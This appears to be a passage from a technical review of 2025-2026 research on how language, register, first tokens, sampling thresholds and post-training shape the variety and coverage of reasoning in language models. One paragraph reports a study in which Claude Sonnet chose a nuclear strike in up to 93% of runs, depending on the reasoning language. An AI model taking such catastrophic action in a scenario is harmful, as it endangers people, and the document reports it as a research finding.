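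Without restrictions, the models mixed languages more as the puzzles got harder, but they usually still answered in the language of the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that this mixing can help a model reason. The results with restrictions only partly support that, because the models usually did at least as well using Latin letters alone as using both Latin letters and Chinese characters.

The method controls script, not language, so "Latin letters only" permits English, French or phonetically spelled Hindi. Results vary widely between models. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% when allowed both Arabic script and Chinese characters, but the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 31%. The broad patterns are more reliable than any single score, especially the advantage of Latin letters for Hindi, which appeared in all three models.

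### Rewarding a single language

Developers sometimes train models to keep their working in one language because users find mixed languages hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for this, which is the share of words in the working that belong to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the rewards for correct answers and other qualities. Suppose the target is English and a correct answer earns 1 point. A correct solution with 70% of its words in English then earns 1.7 points, and one entirely in English earns 2. A wrong solution entirely in English earns 1. The training therefore favours consistent language among correct solutions, but still rewards a correct solution in mixed languages more than a wrong one entirely in English.

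DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without this reward. The model trained without it increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward left performance in mathematics comparable but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek considered this loss worth accepting for more readable text, but reported it only in graphs, without a percentage. The experiment covered one small model, so the size of the loss in the full 671-billion-parameter model is unknown.

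*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in many languages. Removing the language reward increased accuracy, but the model then responded to every question in English. The developers of two more recent reasoning models, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, still used a language reward to discourage switching between languages, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026).

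DeepSeek's small drop in performance and Qi and colleagues' large one are not directly comparable, since they come from different models and tests. One plausible reason for the difference is that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which lets a model adapt to the constraint, while Qi and colleagues inserted a sentence at the start of the model's working, which does not. DeepSeek's base model had also learned mainly from Chinese and English text, whereas Qi and colleagues required reasoning in several languages that had much less training data.

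### Lack of practice or a limit of the language

A model that reasons badly in Hindi has probably seen too little reasoning in Hindi. It is implausible that Hindi can't express the necessary inferences, because people solve logic puzzles in it. If lack of practice is the limit, accuracy should depend on the training data and improve with suitable training, whereas a limit in the language should keep accuracy low however much the model is trained.

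The evidence favours practice as the explanation. Wang and colleagues' models solved 65% of Chinese puzzles using only Chinese characters, so Chinese was clearly adequate for this kind of reasoning. They solved only 57% of English puzzles that way, compared with 82% in Latin letters. That loss must have come from something other than a limit of Chinese, such as the difficulty of reading a problem in one language and working in another.

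*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models reverted to reasoning in the language that had dominated their original training. Their performance in languages with little training data fell severely. Rewarding correct answers would produce this pattern if a model starts out better at reasoning in one language, because attempts in that language earn more rewards and become more common, leaving less practice in the others. An initial difference in practice could therefore grow during training even if no language is worse for reasoning.

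Losses from reasoning outside English can also be small when training is more thorough. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* cites a 2026 study by Gurgurov and colleagues, who used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and reported little loss of performance. These languages are well represented in training data and use the Latin script, so the result may not extend to Telugu or Swahili.

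Tokenization is another possible cause, separate from practice and expressive power. If a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, splits Hindi words into more pieces than English ones, the same argument takes more tokens in Hindi and is more likely to reach the limit. Comparisons between languages should therefore report how many attempts went unfinished, as Li and Zhou did for registers.

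The same distinction applies to assistant style. Suppose a chat model does worse when asked to reason in slang. It may have had much more practice writing formal solutions than slangy ones. If so, the result doesn't show whether slang is worse for reasoning, or that the formal style improved the model. A fair comparison needs models with equal practice in each style on the same problems, which is why Li and Zhou's terse modern control is useful.

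### Languages as a source of different attempts

Some researchers have tried to benefit from the differences between languages. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 18,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. For each problem, a model wrote one response in a language of its choice and four in randomly chosen languages. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for following the required format.

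The training method, a version of an algorithm called GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all five responses are well formatted but wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If one is correct, the rewards are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct response gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5, so training makes the correct one more likely. Varying the language could help by raising the chance that at least one response is correct.

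To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a control model on the same multilingual problems with responses only in English. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four tests in English was 63.9% before training, 66.8% after training with English responses, and 70.6% after training with mixed languages. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 45.8%, 46.9% and 48.6%. On a test of common sense, which neither training set covered, Qwen's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.5% with English responses and rose to 82.0% with mixed languages.

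These results suggest that always practising in one language can leave a model less able than it could have been. They are more relevant to assistant style than the forced-language experiments, because they concern what a model learns from its own attempts. But Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and did not sort the responses by reasoning path. Different languages may have led to different arguments, or they may only have made the attempts more random. A control with more varied English, from a higher sampling temperature or several registers, would help to separate these explanations. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On the hardest of the four tests, the model trained in mixed languages solved 37 of the 125 problems, and the model trained only in English solved 33.

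*x1* (2026) trains a model to choose a language for each question. It compares a response reasoned in English with one reasoned in another language, keeps the one with the better answer, and discards ties. This could teach a model when a language is useful, but it could also reward luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in either language, one attempt in each will produce different outcomes half the time, and the method will record a false advantage for one language. Several attempts in each language would reduce this error. *ExpLang* (2026) also has the model select a thinking language during reinforcement learning.

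On questions without a correct answer, the language a model writes its reasoning in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on a scenario about launching nuclear weapons. When the prompt and the reasoning were both in English, the model chose to launch in 93% of runs. When the prompt stayed in English but the reasoning was in Japanese, this fell to 37%. With a Japanese prompt, the model chose to launch in 80% of runs when it reasoned in English and 7% when it reasoned in Japanese. Because the first two conditions used the same English prompt, a bad translation of the scenario can't explain the difference between them.

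This is stronger evidence of a change in reasoning than a difference in vocabulary would be, though it doesn't show which inferences changed. Japanese text about nuclear weapons may bring up different considerations, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, which the model could also discuss in English if asked. The instruction to reason in a set language also had a large effect of its own. Telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. Comparing analysis in Japanese (37%) with the ordinary English prompt (40%) would have shown almost no effect of language.

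## How the first words of a response select a strategy

A different first word is sometimes enough to switch a model to another way of reasoning, even when the language and register stay the same. Every later token depends on the opening the model samples, so an opening that usually came before one strategy in the training data makes that strategy more likely. Training a model to favour one opening therefore makes the strategies that follow other openings rarer, just as favouring formal wording made the elimination argument rarer in the tournament example.

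### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested where this link comes from. In a late stage of training for the base model Olmo-3-7B, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". When the researchers started the model's response with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without this help. Starting the response with two fixed tokens also raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%.

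The researchers then repeated a shortened version of that training stage, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. Responses that began with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time after training on the original data and 37.2% of the time after training on the edited data.

After the edit, the chance that the model would choose "Okay" at that point had fallen from 15% to about one in two million, but the model still reasoned well when given the word, with 38.3% correct. This pattern resembles the default claim. A further edit put "Okay" in front of short questions in the training data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a question of its own, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

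Starting with "Okay" also made the released model's responses longer, and the extra computation could have helped. But "Okay" still improved accuracy when Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, at limits of 1,000 tokens and above. Some other openings doubled response length and lowered accuracy.

### Choices that the training data does not explain

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) examines how training can make a model commit to one option. It defines a "fork in the road" as a point in a worked solution where several continuations are viable and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

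One task gives a list of equations, such as n = 10, m = n + 12, k = m + 3, l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2, and asks for x. Two chains start at n, but only the one through l leads to x. A forward solution begins by calculating l = 29, with no stated reason for starting with l rather than m. A reverse solution begins with x = j + 2, replaces j to get x = l + 19, and continues back to n, with only one possible substitution at each step.

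The researchers fine-tuned two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on longer problems of this kind, making 16 passes over the same 6,400 examples. When trained on reverse solutions, both models quickly reached near-perfect pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts) and stayed there. When they were trained on forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell.

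An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. Suppose a model has an equal chance of choosing the correct or the incorrect chain on each attempt and makes no other mistakes. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it choose the same chain every time it attempts a given problem, and that chain is correct on 60% of problems, pass@1 rises to 60% but pass@8 falls to 60%, because the other seven attempts repeat the first.

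The real models did become much more confident in their first step, even when it was wrong. Just reordering the equations could change which chain they chose.

Forward and reverse solutions also differ in the calculations they require, so Nguyen and colleagues trained the models on a third version that kept the forward order but first listed the variables the target depends on and named the correct branch. After 16 passes through the data, the smaller model had a pass@1 of 93% and a pass@32 of 100%, and the larger had 80% and 100%. The forward order alone therefore can't explain the loss. However, a model has to trace the chain back from the target to write the added sentence, so the sentence both justifies a choice and lets the model write out a search that it may be unable to do silently.

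Reinforcement learning caused the same loss of coverage in models first trained on forward solutions, but not in models first trained on reverse ones. The unexplained choice therefore seems to matter under both training methods.

### One kind of solution or two

In the equation task, the wrong chain never leads to the answer. To study a case where either choice can work, the researchers used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with solutions in prose and in Python code. They made two training sets, each half prose and half code. Each problem had only one kind of solution in the first set and both kinds in the second.

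With one kind per problem, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k for larger k eventually fell sharply. With both kinds, pass@k for larger k fell only slightly. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B produced the same pattern.

The models trained on one kind of solution per problem increasingly used almost entirely prose or almost entirely code for each new problem. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to spurious cues, which are features of a problem that happened to go with one kind of solution in training. The models trained on both kinds for every problem kept a more even mixture.

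Adding casual solutions to a formal training set might therefore not be enough to keep a model's reasoning varied, because the model could learn to reason casually about some problems and formally about others. Giving the same problem several solutions should work better. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar result for board games. Fine-tuning on one optimal move per position made play less varied than its accuracy required, and including several optimal moves partly prevented this.

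### "Okay" and "To"

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models learned from responses written by R1, which often stop to check a step or try another approach, and from responses written by the older DeepSeek-V3, which tend to go straight to an answer. Nguyen and colleagues chose the first word of the models' reasoning and let them continue. Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be casual, with checks and backtracking, while reasoning that began with "To" tended to be a tidy, direct derivation. Across models and mathematics tests, changing the first word changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

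One problem was to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. By default, the 8-billion-parameter model began with "First". It correctly worked out that 6 + 5 gives a 4 and a carried 1, but then left out the 4 and answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it also converted the numbers to base 10, where the sum is 48 + 35 = 83. It used this to check its base-7 addition and gave the correct answer, 146. The opening therefore changed the model's method as well as its wording. On arithmetic of this kind, openings that led to backtracking improved performance by up to 60%.

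The same habit can lead to wrong answers on simple factual questions. Asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when its reasoning began with "The". When its reasoning began with "Okay", the model wrote that the capital was Athens, then expressed doubt and eventually answered Thessaloniki. Direct openings such as "To" generally worked better on questions about capitals, but by default the models reasoned at greater length.

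These models tend to check their work when their wording is casual but not when it is formal. The "chicken" experiment suggests that this depends on which words appeared with which kind of reasoning in training, not on anything inherent in casual English. Training on formal solutions with just as much checking could presumably teach a model to check its work in formal prose.

### How one word keeps its influence

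The first word of a response can change how long a model reasons, even when the text right after it stays the same. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by replacing the first token of a partly written response, keeping the next 199 tokens unchanged and letting the model continue. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" shortened the rest of the reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

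The opposite change had a larger effect on accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems. Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" in the 8-billion-parameter model's responses raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.8%, even though the next 199 tokens still came from a response with the original opening.

The first token had most of its influence at a small number of later positions, where the model attended more to it. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for roughly 69–82% of the difference in next-token probabilities. Blocking attention to the first token at sensitive positions reduced the length difference between responses starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" by 51–96%.

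Models can also have difficulty recovering from an early mistake. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with either a correct solution or the same solution with its result changed by 1 or 10. The model answered correctly 94.8% of the time after the correct solution and 28.5% of the time after the altered one. This experiment changed a result and not a strategy, but it shows that even a model trained to check its work can fail to correct an error early in its reasoning.

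### Recovering coverage with different openings

If training has only made useful openings rare, forcing the model to use them should recover some of the missing solutions. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with the same two small models, which they had fine-tuned on other mathematics solutions. As training continued, pass@1 rose but pass@k for larger k fell. They then chose the first token of each attempt at random from the eight most probable and let the model continue normally. This made little difference early in training but raised pass@k substantially later.

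Comparing the method with higher sampling temperatures tests whether any added randomness would have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Model and passes through the data | Attempts | Eight openings | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 1 pass | 8 | 73 | 62 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 1 pass | 64 | 92 | 88 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 8 passes | 8 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
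| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 8 passes | 64 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| EvoLM-1B, 1 pass | 8 | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| EvoLM-1B, 1 pass | 64 | 72 | 66 | 33 |
| EvoLM-1B, 8 passes | 8 | 48 | 46 | 42 |
| EvoLM-1B, 8 passes | 64 | 79 | 80 | 76 |

After one pass, varying the opening worked much better than raising the temperature. After eight passes, when there was lost coverage to recover, varying the opening no longer had an advantage at 64 attempts. The recovery is good evidence that training had suppressed correct solutions without removing them, but weaker evidence that the opening in particular was responsible, since raising the temperature eventually recovered about as many.

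### Tests on larger models

Larger models can also depend heavily on the first word. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, made a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model begin its responses with "To". The responses became 3.3 times shorter on average, and the model kept only 68% of its original accuracy on demanding tasks, compared with 60% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

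Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the first token affected accuracy much less in other large models. They compared GSM8K responses that started with each model's most probable first token with responses that started with its 20th most probable.

| Model | Average probability of top opening | Accuracy with top opening | Accuracy with 20th opening |
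|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.3% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 99.5% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

These problems are easy for such models, which may hide a larger effect. But smaller models also lost only 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points on harder problems. The distilled DeepSeek models may be unusually sensitive because their training data combined two contrasting ways of reasoning, each with its own typical openings.

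The base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability over more openings, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the first opening to 55.3% with the 20th. After post-training, the model preferred one opening much more strongly, but the choice of opening affected its accuracy on these problems far less.

Accuracy can stay the same while the reasoning changes. Kim and No found that attempts with different openings were less alike in meaning than ordinary attempts, even with the first token removed. However, their automatic similarity measure doesn't show how many different reasoning paths the attempts took.

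Varying the openings during reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 37.6% with the usual method to 43.8%, and its pass@64 from 69.0% to 71.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 40.9% to 45.0%. Training with the same few openings had apparently kept the models from finding some useful solutions.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a typical assistant opening, though it measured explanations instead of reasoning. Suppressing openings such as "Certainly!" made the most fragile model's responses 40% less comprehensive. Banning commas or common words also reduced comprehensiveness in instruction-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters, but had no systematic effect on base models. When the models wrote freely first and then rewrote without the banned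 item, they recovered 59–96% of their original length, so they could evidently still write a full response under the restriction.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could also partly predict a response's length from the model's internal activity before it wrote the first word. An opening may therefore reflect a plan the model has already formed, but the experiments that force an opening show that the first word also has its own effect.

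### When a sampling setting closes a route

Software often restricts which tokens a model can choose. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. DeepSeek recommends a threshold of 95% for its distilled models.

Suppose a model gives "To" a probability of 70%, "First" 20%, "Let" 7% and "Okay" 3%, and that only "Okay" leads it to check its work. The first three add up to 97%, so a 95% threshold keeps them and removes "Okay". The model will then never start with "Okay", however many attempts it makes, whereas without the threshold it would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts.

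A low temperature makes this more likely. At DeepSeek's recommended temperature of 0.6, the probabilities of "To" and "First" in this example become about 87% and 11%. If the software applies the temperature before the threshold, it removes "Let" as well. In two of the large models that Kim and No tested, the most likely opening had an average probability of more than 95%, so on a typical problem this threshold would leave only that opening.

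The model is kept from starting with "Okay" only under those settings. Supplying the word directly would get around the restriction, and a model that starts with "To" might still check its work later. But an experimenter who leaves the threshold on could conclude that the model has lost an approach that the threshold is only suppressing, however many attempts they make. Nguyen and colleagues used a 95% threshold in their prose-and-code experiment. Once a model strongly preferred one kind of solution to a problem, the threshold could have removed the other kind completely, so the sampling software may have caused some of the measured loss of coverage.

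## Where post-training removes variety, and whether the paths are gone

Varying the opening word recovered some of the solutions that fine-tuning had made rare in two small models. But chat models go through several stages of training, any of which could make solutions rare. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the variety of a model's responses changes at each stage.

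### Thirteen versions of one model

The study tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a copy after each training stage. One is the base model, three are from the Think line, which writes out long reasoning before answering, and three are from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

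Each version wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers used another model to turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then compared all 120 pairs:

variety of meaning = 1 − average similarity of the 120 pairs

A score of 0 means all 16 responses mean the same thing, and a score near 1 means they have little in common. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording separately, by counting distinct phrases of up to five tokens and adjusting for length. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, averaged over all tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

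| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The SFT examples for the Think line came from only two teachers, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more teachers preserve more variety. This is plausible, but the Instruct set also differs by leaving out the long reasoning and adding examples of calling software functions.

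The Instruct line's 38% loss also follows SFT that started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from a fresh base model. Only 38% of the variety was left at that point, and the Instruct SFT raised it to 62%. Further fine-tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. This is only weak evidence against a permanent loss, because 2.2 million examples is a lot of retraining and the new variety may have come from the new teachers.

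RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety, because on many tasks the training had changed the model very little. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% right on the first attempt and the RL-Zero versions got 50–61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. As the last stage of Instruct training, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems.

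Most of the loss of variety therefore happened during SFT and DPO, which also teach the model the assistant style. This is consistent with the style narrowing reasoning, but it can't confirm it, because the same training examples also teach reasoning steps and opinions.

### Varied wording, similar stories

In story writing, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of distinct responses among the 16 also fell, from 6.9 to 2.6. The final model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories, so a reader looking for repeated phrases could have mistakenly concluded that it had become more varied.

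A model's answers can therefore become less varied in meaning without becoming uniform in style. On geometry problems, variety of meaning fell while variety of wording rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45. On GSM8K both fell, wording from 0.45 to 0.32 and meaning from 0.17 to 0.05. A model could also do the reverse and present many different arguments in the same formal prose.

The contrast in the stories may be somewhat exaggerated. A base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence uses fewer different phrases, so part of the rise in variety of wording may only mean that the trained model repeats itself less. Some of the base model's variety of meaning may also have come from incoherent stories. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The trained model's stories also contradicted one another nearly as much as the base model's did, which suggests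 that they still differed in their details.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that makes many different mistakes scores high on variety, so correcting the mistakes lowers its score. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among only the correct answers. On GSM8K, variety among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. By this calculation, about 70% of the loss was real narrowing.

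Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates, which may average over more versions of the model, are 57–64% for mathematics, 83% for instructions with checkable rules, and 38% and less than 10% for two sets of programming problems. These comparisons are approximate because a problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice, and the base model solves fewer problems that often.

Less variety did not usually mean fewer solved problems. The table compares variety of meaning with the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

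| Task | Variety: base | Variety: Instruct | Variety: Think | Solved: base | Solved: Instruct | Solved: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.122 | 50.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Writing short programs | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.239 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 61.0 | 76.2 | 65.5 |
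| Following checkable rules | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.196 | 74.1 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.075 | 28.5 | 19.6 | 19.3 |

Coverage held steady or rose on every task except the last, where many questions have a popular but false answer. Narrowing did harm there, because the trained models tended to settle on the misconception and extra attempts mostly repeated the same error. The good results on the other tasks don't rule out losses among rarer solutions, because a solution that appears in 1% of attempts has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16.

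### Answering without the working

Writing out long reasoning might itself make a model's answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their working by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. On GSM8K, the final model's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but its variety barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They concluded that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format of its responses.

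Summaries are an exception in these results. Without the reasoning steps, variety in summaries of online posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, but quality fell, so some of the new variety probably came from bad summaries.

If the narrowing depended only on words used during the task, as the Russian speakers' advantage with blues seemed to, removing the written working should have reduced it. It mostly didn't, which suggests a more lasting change. But the test did not force the model to reason silently. Its answers to GSM8K problems averaged 137 words across the 13 versions, long enough to write out a solution.

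Karouzos and colleagues also note that they measured the variety of final answers, not of reasoning paths. They removed the Think models' working before measuring anything. A model might work out that a 100-player knockout tournament takes 99 matches by adding up the rounds in one attempt and by counting eliminated players in another. If it then presented the same solution both times, their measure would miss the difference.

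Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, measured the variety of the reasoning itself in models that answer questions about images. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and turned the written reasoning into vectors. Its variety dropped sharply within the first 20 training steps. In a separate comparison of published models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems with four attempts.

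Some of the differences were clearly differences in method. On one geometry problem, a trained model kept setting up equations and making mistakes, while its base model also checked possible answers. On a problem about counting objects, the trained model listed them one by one, while the base model found a shorter solution by elimination. But these are selected examples, and the overall measure can't distinguish a new method from new wording.

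### Whether reinforcement learning loses solutions

Four attempts are too few to tell whether a trained model has lost a method or only uses it less. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the same comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

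With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also tested whether the trained model fell behind only because its responses had become less random. Raising its temperature until its responses were as random as the base model's helped slightly, but the trained model was still behind.

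Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable without giving it new reasoning paths. As further evidence, they measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It predicted them about as well as it predicted its own most typical solutions. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible.

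However, perplexity, the measure Yue and colleagues used, is an average over tokens, so it can barely reflect a single very unlikely token. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives a probability of one in a million to the one that begins a new idea. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%, so the solution would look typical even though the base model would almost never write it.

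By contrast, a model trained to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training was SFT on a teacher's reasoning, the same kind that removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's Think line. A model can therefore give less varied answers and still solve more problems, so a fall in variety alone is poor evidence of lost ability.

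### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. They argue that it spends too long on problems the model can already solve. In a typical set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

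pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256

which falls short of 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but can hardly increase its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Meanwhile, it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already prefers, which may make others rarer on this problem and elsewhere.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. So most of the benefit came early, and later training mainly reduced coverage.

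Of 976 problems not used in training, the base model had failed 265 in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. After training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but failed 152 of the 711, so coverage fell overall despite some new successes.

Chance can produce such changes, since a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally common on average, so losing 152 problems and gaining 38 is good evidence of real losses. The evidence for the gains is weaker, because the model answered 21 of the 38 correctly only once and only three at least five times. Chen and colleagues calculate that five correct answers are unlikely to arise by chance on a problem where training made no difference.

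Their experiment with selective training is better evidence that the loss is avoidable. When they trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256. A method based on this idea raised pass@1 on a test of undergraduate science and mathematics problems from 24.4% to 37.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 80.9% to 81.1%. A standard method lowered pass@256 on the same test to 72.4%. These results come from a single run of each method on one model.

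Selective training is weaker evidence that the model learned new reasoning. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the training has no correct solution to reinforce. It can only make the wrong ones less likely, which makes other responses more likely. The model may also have already been able to solve many of the problems it failed eight times. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all eight 66% of the time. The training may therefore have mainly made rare solutions more likely.

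Both papers report that ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce coverage, but neither establishes that the model can no longer reach the missing solutions. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have as much as a 1.2% chance of solving it on each attempt. Neither paper attributes the loss to style. The training rewarded correct answers, so if it favoured a way of writing, that was because successful attempts tended to use it.

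### Approaches a model can list but rarely tries

One way to find out whether a trained model still has other methods is to ask for them. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, on programming problems it had solved in at most two of 64 attempts. They had the model list several approaches to each problem and write a solution using each one. They then fine-tuned it on the solutions that worked, leaving out the instructions that had prompted them.

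On hard problems from two other collections, the original model solved 5.2% at least once in 64 attempts, and the retrained model solved 17.5%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from ordinary sampling raised the figure only to 6.5%, even with 16 times as many attempts to choose from. At a higher temperature it reached about 8%.

Even fine-tuning on only the varied solutions that failed raised it to 14.8%. Since these contained no correct answers to imitate, the model probably benefited from practising a wider range of approaches. It could already produce those approaches when asked, so they were suppressed rather than lost. But Gurung and colleagues didn't test the base model, so they can't show what suppressed the approaches. The retrained model still failed most of the hard problems.

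### Proofs of open problems

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence on a much larger scale. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

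According to Leech and colleagues, most of OpenAI's 372 results are general proofs, and only 78, or 21%, are counterexamples. This mix doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by trying huge numbers of candidates until one disproves a conjecture, which would require little original reasoning.

If these models had ordinary assistant training, their proofs are strong evidence against a broad version of the strong claim, in which assistant style prevents original reasoning in general. But a company's internal model may not have had the same training as its chat assistants. If developers trained it mainly for mathematics and skipped the assistant stages, its proofs would be little evidence about assistant style. The style in which the model reasoned also matters, and OpenAI released prompts and condensed accounts of its attempts for only ten of the results.

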